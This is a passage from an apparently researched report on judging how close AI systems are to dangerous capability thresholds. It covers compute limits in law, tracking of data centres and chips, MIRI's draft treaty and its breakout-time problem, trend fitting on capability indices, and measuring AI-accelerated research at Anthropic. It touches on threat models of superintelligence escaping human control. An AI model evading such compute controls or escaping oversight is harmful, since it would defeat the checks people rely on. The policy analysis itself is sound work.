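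Nobody knows which figure is right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, explains why the usual forecasting method does not settle the question. Developers use scaling laws to estimate how much a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as training compute grows. But the error rate does not directly measure skill at hacking or biology, and the laws hold only while the algorithms and data quality stay the same.

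Algorithms have in fact improved quickly, which is why researchers also use effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for those improvements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If so,

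effective compute = training compute × 3ᵗ

where t is the number of years since the base year. A run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now would be worth 9 × 10²⁵ with today's methods, and whatever takes 10²⁶ today would take 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. With the range of doubling times mentioned earlier, 4.5 to 14.3 months, that tenfold saving could take anywhere from 15 months to four years. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

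### The legal lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider can contest the presumption but has to make the case itself, and it may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figure.

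Crossing one of these thresholds brings closer scrutiny and some extra duties, but being above or below a threshold does not establish whether a model is dangerous or safe. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold.

The EU's threshold dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which the Act requires when technology makes it necessary, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Since August the Commission has also been able to inspect models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so if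 the threshold covers too many models, its staff could spend much of their time on ones well behind the best.

### Enough to run a million copies

Running a model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token. The active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token, often a small fraction of the total. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and an agent running on it at 50 tokens per second needs about 10¹³ operations per second.

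Suppose the 100,000 chips from the first example now run this model at 10% of their top speed. The inputs are again illustrative. The chips do 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 = 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is enough for

10¹⁹ / 10¹³ = 10⁶, or one million agents at once

A developer that can train a model with 10²⁶ operations in a month can run about a million copies of it on the same chips as soon as training ends.

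The 10% is lower than the 40% in training because memory is usually the bottleneck when a model generates text. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights and a stored record of everything the agent has read and written. Many agents can share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own record, which grows with the length of the task. Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if each request to Kimi K2.6 contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, which is closer to what a long coding task needs, the estimate fell to 500 million tokens a second. If long tasks cut the illustrative cluster's capacity by the same factor of 40, it would support 25,000 agents instead of a million.

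On the other hand, agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, which frees the chips for other agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a more direct measurement. Testers replay real coding sessions of up to 200 turns on a computer system and add agents until the responses become too slow. The result, in agents per megawatt, varies with the chips and the software. Artificial Analysis found that new software settings were improving it almost daily for one model. To estimate how many copies a data centre could run, an assessor would do better to start from such a measurement than from the formula.

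A million agents would also not do the work of a million people. They could easily divide up the work of breaking into many companies, but research is harder to divide and recombine. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that this could hold back progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Customers also need the chips. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold, so a developer that wanted a million agents for itself would have to turn customers away.

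Chip counts understate how fast capacity for agents is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations rose 2.6-fold.

### What outsiders can see, and how late

A large data centre is visible long before it can train AI models. Developers apply for permits, clear land and connect power, which takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years at the largest sites, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then studies satellite images and any permits.

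The satellite images show cooling equipment, which sits outside the buildings or on their roofs. Analysts count the units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the chips could draw. TechSpot reports that this estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. The analysts then convert power into computing capacity, which depends on the chips inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the record for one site in Nebraska, projects that power will grow 1.7-fold by the third quarter of 2028 while computing capacity grows 4.5-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The record lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Satellite images can't show who is using the chips, or whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

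Chip sales figures cover the whole world but are published with a delay. Epoch AI calculates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its quarterly revenue by estimated prices. By November 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips, but Epoch AI noted that Nvidia's latest accounts, which ran to July, showed no Rubin sales. Chips also take time to install after delivery, and Epoch AI warns that some may never run. Developers rarely say how many chips they use, but OpenAI disclosed its total power capacity, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* used that figure to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

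Announcements are the earliest but least reliable evidence. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, says data centres with their own power plants could add 10 gigawatts in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, but it doubts this will happen. New Mexico had already blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.45-gigawatt plant at one of OpenAI's sites.

In June 2026 Epoch AI published expected dates for the largest sites. Readers can now compare these with its November estimates to check how well the public records predict what developers will have a few months later.

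| Site | Capacity expected in June (H100-equivalents) | Expected by | Estimate in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 820,000 | 21 June | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1 July | 1,475,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million | 1 October | 770,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | 1 November | 1,019,000 |

Two of the four projections were almost exactly right, one site had grown well past its projection, and Prometheus had hardly grown since May. Some of the differences may come from revised estimates rather than construction. Errors of a quarter or a third are small compared with the uncertainty about what level of compute is dangerous.

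Coverage has improved quickly as well. The first version of the records, in November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 they covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The records now cover 99 sites, whose chips and related equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

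The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while new capacity added worldwide has doubled about every nine months since the start of 2024. Epoch AI sees hints that worldwide growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total stock in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped another two million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google.

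### Why compute is a poor measure of nearness

The most obvious problem with a fixed legal compute threshold is that algorithms become three times more efficient each year on average, so models below the threshold can be increasingly capable. Lowering the threshold by a factor of three each year would correct for the average improvement, but not for another advance like the transformer, which nobody would have planned for.

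Developers have also learned to improve results by letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it. None of that computing counts towards the legal thresholds, and the amounts are tiny by comparison. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for a simulated attack, and performance was still rising at that limit. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that comes to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one five-millionth of a 10²⁶ training run. A model could therefore become substantially better at breaking into a network without any increase in its training compute.

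Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, lets the small model gain skills with much less computing than it would otherwise need. Under EU guidelines, a distilled model's total includes the compute used for the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This rule works when a company distils its own model, but a company that secretly distils a rival's has little reason to report it and probably doesn't know the rival's total.

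The falling cost of running models matters for the second question, how many copies someone can afford. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. If costs fall 13-fold in a year, a criminal group that could pay for 1,000 attempts at an attack this year could pay for 13,000 next year with the same money, even if nobody built another data centre.

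All these errors tend to make someone who watches only chips and training runs think the threshold is further off than it is.

### The case for counting chips anyway

MIRI argues that testing a finished model may come too late, whereas a regulator can enforce a limit on training compute before the model exists. Chips are also expensive and specialised, and few companies own them in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

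This argument is strong for very large clusters. Nobody can hide a site that draws as much power as a city, and the time it takes to build one gives a year or more of notice, which a capability test cannot. The argument is weaker for smaller clusters. More than half of the world's AI capacity was still missing from Epoch AI's records in September, much of it presumably at smaller sites. Clusters far below the record size can also be large enough to matter. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same as the illustrative cluster that reaches 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

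Chip counts are therefore most useful for ruling out possibilities, such as a training run above a certain size before a certain date, or a group running more than a certain number of copies of a model. A model below those limits is not necessarily safe.

### Making the infrastructure the threshold

Some people would use computing capacity itself as the threshold, to avoid having to measure danger directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would limit the compute used to train and run AI systems, under an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

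The most detailed version is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. To prove a violation, an inspector would only need to show that a run or cluster was too big.

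The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. MIRI says a training run of that size costs around a million dollars. It also says that today's frontier models, though well above the limit, do not yet pose the danger the treaty addresses, which is superintelligence escaping human control. MIRI sets the limit so low because nobody knows where the danger starts and because algorithms will have improved by the time any treaty takes effect, but it admits that even this limit is a gamble.

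The limit on clusters is meant to back up the limit on training. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, long enough that someone might notice. But the same chips would reach 10²² in just over a week, so a cluster small enough to be exempt from monitoring could complete a training run that is supposed to be monitored. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably, so the 10²² threshold would depend largely on people choosing to obey it.

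The draft also bans research into better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in about four years a training run of 10²² operations would match one of 10²⁴ today, and eventually home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the weakest part of the plan. An infrastructure threshold is appealing because inspectors can check it by counting chips, and they can't check research that way.

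Another difficulty, which Scher and colleagues raise, is breakout time. The treaty lets countries keep their chips in monitored facilities and use them to run existing models. On the illustrative figures above, a government that expelled the inspectors from a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in 29 days. Economic sanctions take far longer to work. Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time to a decade or more but would end most of today's uses of AI, so Scher and colleagues rely on inspection and the threat of quick enforcement.

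A reader replying to MIRI's explanation on the forum LessWrong thought superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ operations, which one H100 could do in just over a day. No limit on chips could prevent that, so the reader concluded that policy should not depend on one. Others will object that the treaty would forgo useful AI systems and give governments new powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which they consider a greater threat to freedom. That reply will persuade only those who already think superintelligence is possible fairly soon.

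They also accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

Delay also makes a treaty based on training less effective. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, or could largely automate AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Ten months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra is not a superintelligence, but a ban on new training runs would do nothing about the copies that already exist.

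## Estimating the speed of progress and the time left

To convert a gap into months, an assessor needs to know how fast developers are closing it. Assessors often know the speed better than the gap, because an error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, for example, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

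Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of two months, or 334 working hours, and the best model's horizon is 40 hours. The horizon has to double about three times, which takes 13 months if it doubles every 129 days. A 10% error in the doubling time changes that estimate by about six weeks, while a 2.3-fold error in the model's horizon changes it by five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for.

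### Fitting a trend and testing for a break

The simplest baseline is a straight line through the scores of past models,

score = a + r₀t

where t is the release date and r₀ is the normal speed in points a year. The analyst chooses a and r₀ to make the squared distances between the line and the scores as small as possible. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts fit the line to their logarithms instead.

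A line with a bend in it always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust, so a better fit is not enough to show a break in the trend. A fairer test is whether the bent line predicts scores that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test of this kind on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early models, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the models of the following six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the check. They also tested whether leaving out any single model would change which curve predicted best.

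Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two trend lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the models before them. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained them for. Epoch AI also had only a year of older results on it, which may be too few to detect a change in the trend. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other skills.

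Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. This uncertainty matters more for longer forecasts. Suppose the best model scores 174 on an index, and the top score is rising by 14 points a year. If that speed stays constant, the top score will be 188 in one year and 202 in two. If the speed increases continuously, doubling every year, the scores will be 194 and 235. The forecasts differ by six points after one year and 33 after two, even though both may fit past scores about equally well.

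### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

Claude Mythos Preview fell short of the fivefold speed-up over three months that Anterola and colleagues propose as a threshold, but the size of the shortfall depends on which models an assessor compares. Their rule uses only models that set a company record when they came out. Mythos Preview's immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was just 61 days old, so they went back one model further, to Claude Opus 4.5. The gain over that model, divided by the 134 days between the releases, gives the speed:

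r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The baseline is the speed between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

r₀ = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

Both periods cover 16 points, so the ratio is 357 days divided by 134, or 2.66. Anthropic made a year's normal progress in about four and a half months.

The speed measured against Opus 4.6, which scored 152, is 9 / 61 × 365 = 53.9 points a year, which raises the ratio to 3.29. Much of that difference could be noise. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a published chart, and if each is off by about a point, the typical error in a speed is √2 points divided by the interval in years. This error is 3.9 points a year over 134 days and 8.5 over 61, so it can produce a large apparent acceleration when the interval is short. Even with errors of this size, neither ratio would plausibly reach five.

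The choice of baseline period has a larger effect. Anthropic's scores rose only seven points in the about nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The table shows the same calculation for that period and for the two periods combined.

| Baseline | Speed (points a year) | Ratio against Opus 4.5 | Ratio against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.66 | 3.29 |
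| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.4 | 4.66 | 5.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 3.27 | 4.04 |

An analyst who wanted to find a fivefold acceleration could do so by comparing 61 days of rapid progress with a slower period. The three-month condition rules out that comparison, but the ratio of 4.66 is close enough to five that one or two more points on Mythos Preview's score would have reversed the verdict. All six ratios exceed two, the multiple in Anthropic's own threshold, but Anthropic also requires a full year's worth of extra progress and a plausible link to automated research.

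The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose the speed of progress doubles every year, from 16 points to 32, 64 and 128. If the assessor compares each year with the year before, the ratio is always two and never reaches the fivefold threshold. Progress in the fourth year is eight times as fast as in the first, so a baseline fixed at the first year would trigger the threshold by then. Anterola and colleagues suggest a baseline of either 2018 to 2024, which gives a more precise slope, or 2024 alone, which probably gives a steeper slope and so a threshold that is harder to reach.

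A company can also shift the result through its release dates. If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview 30 days before announcing it, and Opus 4.5 on the day of its release, the interval would be 104 days and the ratio 3.4. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often do not know it.

Estimates of acceleration can also depend on whether a company is compared with its own past or with the whole industry. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but was roughly on trend when outside analysts converted its score to Epoch AI's scale. Todd attributed the difference to the two indices containing different benchmarks. A reader replied that both results used the same Anthropic scores, and that the conversion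 only allowed a comparison with OpenAI and Google. If the reader is right, the results are consistent, because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument in late 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry's best score did not speed up twice, because each company accelerated once and the best score came from whichever company was ahead. The industry's best score is the right series for estimating when anyone will reach a dangerous level. A company's own record is better for detecting whether its AI systems are speeding up its research, provided that the assessor also considers whether the company is catching up with its competitors.

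### Time left when nobody knows where the threshold is

Nobody has located a catastrophic-risk threshold on the ECI. The index averages many skills, and a model could become dangerous in biology at one score and in hacking at another. The calculation below therefore uses an invented threshold to show how uncertainty about its location affects the estimate of the time left.

The starting point and the slower speed are real. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to an analysis that Epoch AI published in September, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose an assessor's best guess for the threshold is 188, with a normal distribution around it and a standard deviation of 7. The assessor then thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that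 the threshold lies between 181 and 195. After t years at a speed of v, the chance that the best model has crossed it is

P = Φ((174 + vt − 188) / 7)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. At 14 points a year, the best score in twelve months is 188, so P = Φ(0) = 50%. At 28 points a year it is 202, so P = Φ(2), or about 98%.

| Time from now | Chance of having crossed at 14 points a year | Chance of having crossed at 28 points a year |
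|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 2% |
| 3 months | 7% | 16% |
| 6 months | 16% | 50% |
| 12 months | 50% | 98% |
| 24 months | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Dividing the gap by the lower speed gives 12 months, but the chance of crossing within six months is already 16%. If the developer will accept at most a 10% chance of crossing before its protections are ready, it has a little over four months at 14 points a year, or about two months at 28 points a year. With a lead time of nine months, it should have started work on them when the best score was about 168 or 169.

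Knowing less about the threshold makes the early risk larger, so an assessor who says that the threshold could be almost anywhere can't also say that there is plenty of time. With a standard deviation of 14 instead of 7, the chance of crossing within twelve months at the lower speed is still 50%, but the chance that the best model has already crossed rises from 2% to 16%. The developer that accepts a 10% chance of having crossed then has no time left.

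If the speed is uncertain too, the assessor should average the probabilities of crossing at each speed, rather than the speeds themselves. If 14 and 28 points a year are equally likely, the chance of crossing within twelve months is 74%. Using the average speed of 21 points a year would give 84%.

It is therefore worth a great deal of effort to find out whether the speed is closer to 14 or 28 points a year. A speed of 28 is not far-fetched, since *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that METR's chart of Anthropic's recent models has a trend of about 29 points a year on the company's own index. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored higher on the public index than the trend in reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted. In the spring, Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend. The evidence for an acceleration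 is now stronger than it was when Mythos Preview was the only release above trend, but a few high scores don't show that the speed has doubled.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then teach it to reason and follow instructions. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 could predict a fixed set of its own code after pretraining alone. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

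Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. Do this for every token, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

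Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months after the bend than in the three or four years before it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, reports that the factor could be from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

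METR does not conclude that AI capability is growing seven times as fast. It finds no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, and in a note of 5 December it offers a hypothesis that could explain this. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens to solve a problem, and improvements in this can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of output tokens in different proportions at different times.

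A simple calculation supports METR's caution. If the ECI had risen at 98 points a year since February, which is seven times 14, it would have gained more than 70 points by November. To reach 174 in November, it would have had to be at about 100 in February, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had already scored 127.

The bend in OpenAI's figures may also have a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with newly available computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model at the bend, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, OpenAI was making up for progress it had missed, and the steep part should end. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have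 treated it as the default explanation.

The shape of the curve fits this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A flat baseline makes any later improvement look large, as Anthropic's slow period did for Mythos Preview. If loss had fallen by 0.044 a year before the bend instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 3.5. In the loss curve Anthropic published on 4 December, the decline also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less clearly. Techkoll reports that METR thinks the difference is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The companies use different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

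Some of the flatness could be a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 60 spread over 100 tokens, or 0.60 each. A new tokenizer that splits the same passage into 80 tokens would raise the average to 0.75 even if the model predicted the passage as well as before. An uncorrected change like this would hide progress in the slow period and exaggerate the bend. The philosopher Toby Ord has also worried that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the result.

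Even a perfect measurement of loss would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain, equal to about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year, came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on this stage.

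Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress is possible at a fixed loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, the ECI score at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the group's best score (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, their scores would rise by about seven points a year without any improvement in pretraining. At that rate, the best score in the invented example would still reach 188 in about two years.

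OpenAI's figures are therefore a reason to give the faster speeds more weight, but not to multiply the speed of progress by seven. The next few models should help to show which explanation is right. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the steep decline had not obviously ended by November.

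### The record of expert forecasts

Experts can consider factors that a fitted trend line leaves out, such as a coming chip shortage or a promising new method. But their recent AI forecasts have been poor, and the errors have mostly been in the same direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most respondents did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. But when the institute had models tested, it found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached that level.

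The mistake about timing also made the experts' estimate of risk too low. The future they had thought was hypothetical had become real by the time the institute published the results, so by their own answers they should have been using the figure that was five times higher.

Within months, the dates in Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms also looked too late. Cotra's forecast of METR's longest time horizon was too low, but the error was much smaller, about three months of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. Cotra was extending a measured trend less than a year ahead, while the survey respondents were guessing when a particular skill would appear.

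Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and people remember forecasts that underestimated progress better than other forecasts. But the cases are reason enough to have the latest models tested for a dangerous capability before relying on an expert's forecast of when it will arrive, since it may already exist.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts for a much broader milestone: AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone who has done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047. AI could still reach a catastrophic-risk threshold soon, because the milestone requires AI to reach that level in all these occupations, while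 a dangerous capability might require only one skill, such as hacking.

Forecasts for a narrower milestone are much earlier. METR's *Notes* include a February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa that has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. It is too early to check either forecast. Kwa's is more relevant to a threshold for automated research, but a model this simple can be wrong, for example if its parameters come from a period of unusually fast progress.

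### Sudden jumps

All these estimates assume that progress is smooth enough to extrapolate, which has been reasonable for broad measures. Anterola and colleagues describe the trends in the ECI and METR's time horizon as remarkably regular, and they cite a check by Ho and colleagues in which the slope of the ECI changed little with the choice of benchmarks. Even after reasoning models caused the largest break in recent years, analysts could fit a trend again within months.

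Broad measures are smooth partly because they are averages. If one of 40 equally weighted benchmarks jumps from 10% to 90%, the average rises by only two points, even though the harm might depend entirely on the skill that benchmark measures. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Similarly, someone could have forecast an ECI score of 174 for late 2026 quite accurately without knowing what a model with that score could do to a power grid.

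A steady improvement in a skill can also produce a sudden change in what an attacker can achieve. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 90% of the time will complete the whole attack 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 95% per step, it will succeed 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. The AI Security Institute saw a similar pattern in its 32-step simulated attack. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of completed steps rose only from 16 to 22, but that was enough for the first full completions. An assessor would have had some warning from the average number of steps, but none from the number of full completions.

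This is a good argument for measuring progress on the parts of a dangerous task as well as on the whole. But measuring the parts does not help to predict jumps that come from a new method. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027, and nobody could predict the date of such a discovery from the trend in past scores. Some people also expect time horizons to rise sharply once models learn general planning, because an agent that can manage a project lasting weeks should be able to manage one lasting months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project for several years.

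A jump and a change of speed have different effects on the time left. If progress runs at 14 points a year, a one-off jump of seven points brings forward the date of reaching any higher score by six months. Doubling the speed halves the time left. The two are hard to tell apart at first because both begin with one surprisingly high score. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models using different subsets of the data and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the chart quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone.

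Assessors can include jumps in the estimate instead of choosing between smooth and sudden progress. In the invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance of an extra ten-point jump during the next year. If it happens, the best score reaches 198 and the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 50% to 92%. The overall chance is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 92% = 58%

Nobody has a well-founded figure for the 20%, but leaving jumps out amounts to setting it to zero.

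## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic in 2026

AI progress would speed up most if AI systems took over much of the research that improves them. Anthropic and METR tried for much of 2026 to measure how far this had happened inside Anthropic, and their estimates kept rising. In April, Anthropic wrote in its test report for Claude Mythos Preview that it was "well short" of a lasting doubling of progress caused by AI. By November, it had declared that its threshold for such a doubling had been met.

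### A staff survey as evidence

In its first risk report, published in February, Anthropic concluded there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including a survey of how staff used the model, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

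METR reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the survey's small sample, overly coarse answer options, and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. Even unanimous answers from a small sample leave considerable uncertainty. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could do a researcher's job, up to 14% of a large staff could still think so, at 95% confidence.

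People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Trials have since become harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were keeping some tasks out of a later trial because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so that trial's estimate was likely too low. A company may therefore overestimate the speed-up if it surveys its staff and underestimate it if it runs a trial. Writing about its own May survey, which asked separately about the speed and the value of people's work, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

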